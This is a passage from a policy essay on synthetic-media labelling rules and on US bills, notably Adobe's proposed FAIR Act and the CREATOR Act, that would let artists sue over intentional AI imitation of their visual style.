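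The final rules resolve some of this. According to Hogan Lovells, they exclude good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, and uses that only improve accessibility or translation without altering the substance. The handshake photograph is still a doubtful case, because removing background objects is a bigger change than adjusting colour. If the exclusion does not cover that edit, the candidate's picture needs a prominent label.

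The government kept the requirement that large platforms verify what users declare, which WITNESS had asked it to withdraw. For a file with no markers, platforms will usually need the kind of detector that Parsons considers too unreliable for the public. WITNESS objected for the same reason, calling AI detection "not an exact science". The final text requires only "reasonable and proportionate" measures, so platforms have some room for error. But a platform that knowingly fails to act on synthetic content breaches its legal duties, while one that wrongly labels a genuine video as synthetic faces no comparable penalty, according to the law firm. Platforms therefore have good reason to label doubtful videos as synthetic, even if some are real.

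## Giving artists a federal right against AI impersonation

Disclosure rules can help people find out that AI made a picture, but they do little for an illustrator whose customers knowingly buy an AI imitation of her prints because it is cheaper. Copyright doesn't help her much either. According to TRAILS's *AI Imitating Artist ‘Style’ Drives Call to Rethink Copyright Law*, it covers only expression fixed in a form such as a painting, photograph or recording. She can sue someone who copies one of her drawings, but generally not someone who sells a new picture in her style.

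Adobe wants Congress to fill this gap. Dana Rao, then its general counsel, argued for this in 2023, and Louise Pentland, its chief legal officer, did so in 2026. No public statement by Parsons on the proposed right has been found, so the request is best attributed to Adobe rather than to him. In his 2023 Senate statement, Parsons made only the more general point that people who create content to deceive the public can face liability.

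### The FAIR Act proposal

Rao described the idea to Axios in July 2023, shortly before testifying to the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee. According to Meyer (2023), in *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, the argument was that closely copying an artist's style used to take a lot of skill and time, but generative AI can do it from a few words, letting the imitator compete with the artist for the same customers.

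*Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (2023) proposed letting artists sue anyone who "intentionally and commercially" impersonates their work using AI tools. Adobe soon named this the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR Act. The testimony left the copying of a person's likeness to a possible federal right of publicity, modelled on state laws that let celebrities sue over unauthorised use of their name or image. By September, in *Why AI?* (2023), Rao had added likeness to the FAIR Act.

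The intent requirement was meant to leave room for ordinary artistic influence. In a post quoted by The Fashion Law, Rao said people should remain free to explore someone's style, build on it and sell the result under their own name, but that someone who types an artist's name into a prompt and passes off the output is "hardly learning from or evolving their style".

Rao also asked for statutory damages, which are sums set by law that a court can award without proof of actual loss. That loss would be very hard for an illustrator to prove, because she rarely knows which buyers of an imitation would otherwise have paid her.

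The person who misused the tool would be liable. Rao said in written answers to the subcommittee (*Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*) that the toolmaker's responsibility should typically depend on its contract with the user.

### A first bill, based on trademark law

Representative Darrell Issa introduced the *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* on 20 December 2024. Trademark law already lets people sue over a false suggestion that they endorse a product. The bill would have applied that law to digital replicas and required courts to presume that a replica was likely to confuse buyers unless the defendant showed otherwise.

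Adobe's *An artist's style is precious* (2024) welcomed the bill. Adobe's *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, a paid message on Axios, described the bill as protecting likeness and voice, and called for a broader right that would also cover style. The bill did cover distinctive characteristics of a person's creative works, but only against copies "identical with, or substantially indistinguishable from" the original characteristic, so it would not have covered looser imitations. The bill had not passed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

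### What the CREATOR Act would do

Representatives Beth Van Duyne, Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee introduced the *CREATOR Act* on 2 June 2026, with Adobe's backing. It would give visual artists the exclusive right to authorise "stylistic impersonation" of their work. It covers only still images, such as illustrations and photographs, so an animator could not use it against an imitation film.

A picture made wholly or materially with AI is a stylistic impersonation if it meets both of these conditions:

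1. Someone intentionally prompted, configured or marketed the AI to emulate the distinctive visual characteristics that the public associates with an artist.
2. The picture combines those characteristics in a way likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, *or* to affect the market for the artist's work.

The "or" makes the right much broader than its name suggests. A seller could label every print "made with AI, not by the artist", mislead nobody, and still be liable because the prints affect the artist's sales.

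The bill excludes general artistic influence and work that people make independently. It also has exceptions for criticism, teaching, news reporting, documentaries, and parody that comments on the artist, unless the use is commercial and intended to mislead. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* lists fan work as unrestricted too, but the bill has no exception for it. The bill covers public distribution as well as sale, so a fan who prompts a model with an artist's name and posts the results for free would probably have to argue that they neither mislead anyone nor affect the artist's market.

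An artist who won could get a court order to stop the imitation. She could also recover either her actual losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages. Statutory damages would run from $10,000 to $100,000 per work for intentional impersonation by a commercial actor, and from $50,000 to $150,000 for "willful violations involving intentional targeting". The bill contains no guidance on how a court should distinguish these two categories.

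The bill gives toolmakers strong protection. The provider of a general-purpose AI system is liable only if it both configured the system to imitate a specifically identified artist and expressly marketed it as able to do so. An artist cannot sue under the bill solely over training data. Websites that host users' pictures must remove an imitation after a valid notice, but they don't have to look for imitations themselves.

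Adobe cites Fabiola Lara, a Philadelphia illustrator, to show why the bill is needed. An AI platform approached her with imitations of her work to show off its technology. It is unclear whether the bill would help in such a case. If the platform runs a general-purpose model, she would need evidence that the platform had set the model up to imitate her in particular and marketed it that way.

The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and was still there at the end of June, according to BillTrack50's *CREATOR Act* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

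The NO FAKES Act, which people often mention alongside it, has got further. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). It had not passed by 21 November, when the head of Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, urged Congress to act (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

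The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* protects a person's voice and visual likeness. It would cover a fake video of an illustrator recommending a set of prints. If the prints imitate her drawings but she does not appear in them, she would need the CREATOR Act.

### A seller who prompts with an illustrator's name

Suppose a seller types a living illustrator's name into a general-purpose image model and sells prints of the resulting pictures online. To win under the CREATOR Act, the illustrator must first show that she has a style as the bill defines it, meaning a set of visual elements that appear consistently in her published work and that the public associates with her. A well-known illustrator could show this with her back catalogue, but a recent graduate with a few published drawings might fail, even if the copying is blatant.

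She must then prove that the pictures came from AI, that the seller meant to imitate her, and that the prints reproduce enough of her style to mislead viewers or affect her market. The prompt would be the best evidence of intent, but it is in the seller's account or the model provider's records, so she would probably need a court's help to get it.

Sometimes the seller's own advertising is enough to show intent. In 2024 the estate of the photographer Ansel Adams complained about a picture on Adobe's stock image site. It was titled "Ansel Adams-Style Landscape Photography" and priced at $79.99, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Ansel Adams Estate Condemns Adobe for Selling A.I.-Generated Images*. Adobe's rules already barred contributors from using other artists' names in prompts, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Removes AI Images in the ‘Style of Ansel Adams’ After Complaint* (2024). Under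 the bill, a title like that would be good evidence.

The illustrator must also prove that the seller knew, or deliberately avoided confirming, that the prints met the bill's definition of stylistic impersonation. This could be the hardest thing to prove. Read literally, the requirement would let a seller admit to copying her look but deny knowing that the prints would affect her sales. Congress could close that loophole by requiring only that the seller knew the prints imitated her style.

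If she proves all of this and the court awards statutory damages, the seller would owe at least $100,000 for ten pictures, or at least $500,000 in the higher category.

If the seller's files still carried a Content Credential, the illustrator could prove the use of AI without hiring a forensic expert. If the credential recorded the model and date, she would also know which company to ask for the prompt. But a credential without the prompt would not prove intent, and the seller could remove it or sell only printed copies. Credentials on her own drawings might be more useful, because signed and dated files would help show how long she had worked in that style.

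If the resemblance is accidental, she has no claim against the seller or the toolmaker, even though she could lose as many sales as in the first case. Suppose the seller had never heard of her, asked for "a fox in a snowy forest", and got a picture that looks like her work. The bill excludes output from general-purpose systems unless there is evidence that someone targeted a particular artist. That could change if the seller noticed the resemblance and began advertising the prints as in her style, because marketing can also establish intent.

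A prompt that describes an artist's style without naming her is harder to judge. The bill treats an artist as "specifically identified" if the prompt expressly refers to even one of her distinctive visual characteristics. A seller who asks for thick white outlines on flat coral shapes may be trying to copy an artist known for that style, or may want the look without having her in mind.

### Whether a law can define style

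The Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told Politico, in an article that Currier reposted, that "style" can mean either features common to a whole genre or the features that make a work recognisably one person's. The bill protects only the second kind, so a court would have to separate the two, and many illustrators work in styles that are partly shared.

*Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* reported that Van Duyne told Axios an ordinary person could easily tell whether someone was imitating an artist. An ordinary person can see that two pictures look alike, but it takes some expertise to know whether many other illustrators draw the same way. Clarke suggested that an independent arbitrator evaluate artists' claims, but the bill does not create one.

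In *Copping My Style*, Smith (2026) feared a wave of lawsuits like the one Marvin Gaye's estate brought over "Blurred Lines", which by Smith's account copied the general style of a Gaye song rather than its melody. Smith expected artists' estates to be especially keen to sue. The bill would let them, since the right lasts for ten years after an artist's death and heirs can renew it for up to fifty.

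Adobe replies that the bill targets deliberate commercial impersonation and does not cover inspiration. This answers much of Smith's objection. The "Blurred Lines" dispute was about music that people wrote, while the CREATOR Act covers only pictures made with AI, so it would not affect a painter who learns from another painter. A prompt containing an artist's name is also much clearer evidence of deliberate imitation than a vague resemblance between two songs.

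The reply is weaker for disputes that never reach a court. A website that receives a complaint can avoid liability by removing the picture, so it has little reason to check whether the style is distinctive. If the user objects, the site must wait at least ten business days before restoring the picture. But the bill sets statutory damages of at least $5,000 for each knowing misrepresentation in a complaint, which should deter some of the worst abuse.

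### Whether the bill mainly protects AI companies

Meyer pointed out in 2023 that the FAIR Act would benefit Adobe and its peers by targeting the impersonator instead of the tool's vendor. The CREATOR Act keeps that approach. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose board included Rao in 2023, supports it, according to the Office of Rep. Beth Van Duyne. The bill also has support outside the software industry, from the Graphic Artists Guild.

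Rao's defence was that Firefly was less likely to imitate living artists than tools trained on the open web, because it was trained on licensed, openly licensed and public-domain images. That may distinguish Adobe from its rivals, but the bill protects those rivals too. Leaving toolmakers' liability to contracts between vendors and users does not help an artist either, because she is not a party to those contracts. She would have to pursue individual sellers, some of them anonymous and many unable to pay $50,000.

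The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* also criticized the bill for not stopping companies from training AI on artists' work without consent. Jace Johnson, Adobe's head of government affairs, responded to this criticism in the company's paid message. He expected the courts to decide the training question, probably by allowing some use of copyrighted works, and argued that Congress could act on AI outputs whatever they decided. That is a sensible reason to pass a law on outputs first, but it doesn't explain why the bill should give toolmakers so few duties.

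It would be unfair to hold the maker of a general-purpose model liable for every picture that resembles somebody's work. But it seems reasonable to require the provider, once an artist objects, to take practical steps to stop users generating imitations by typing her name. Stability AI reportedly made it harder to mimic particular artists with its Stable Diffusion model in November 2022, so some control is possible.

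Adobe may also have a business reason for wanting style to become property. Smith guessed that the company hoped to license artists' styles, and noted that it had not said so when it backed the bill. Rao had told the Senate in 2023 that Adobe was testing a model that would let customers pay to create work in a participating artist's style. Artists could earn money from this, and a legal right would strengthen their negotiating position.

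But the CREATOR Act lets an artist assign the right permanently and sets no limit on the length of a licence. The NO FAKES Act, as introduced, barred people from assigning their voice and likeness rights during their lifetime and capped most licences at ten years. Without similar limits, a young illustrator could sign away control over AI imitations of her style in her first big contract.
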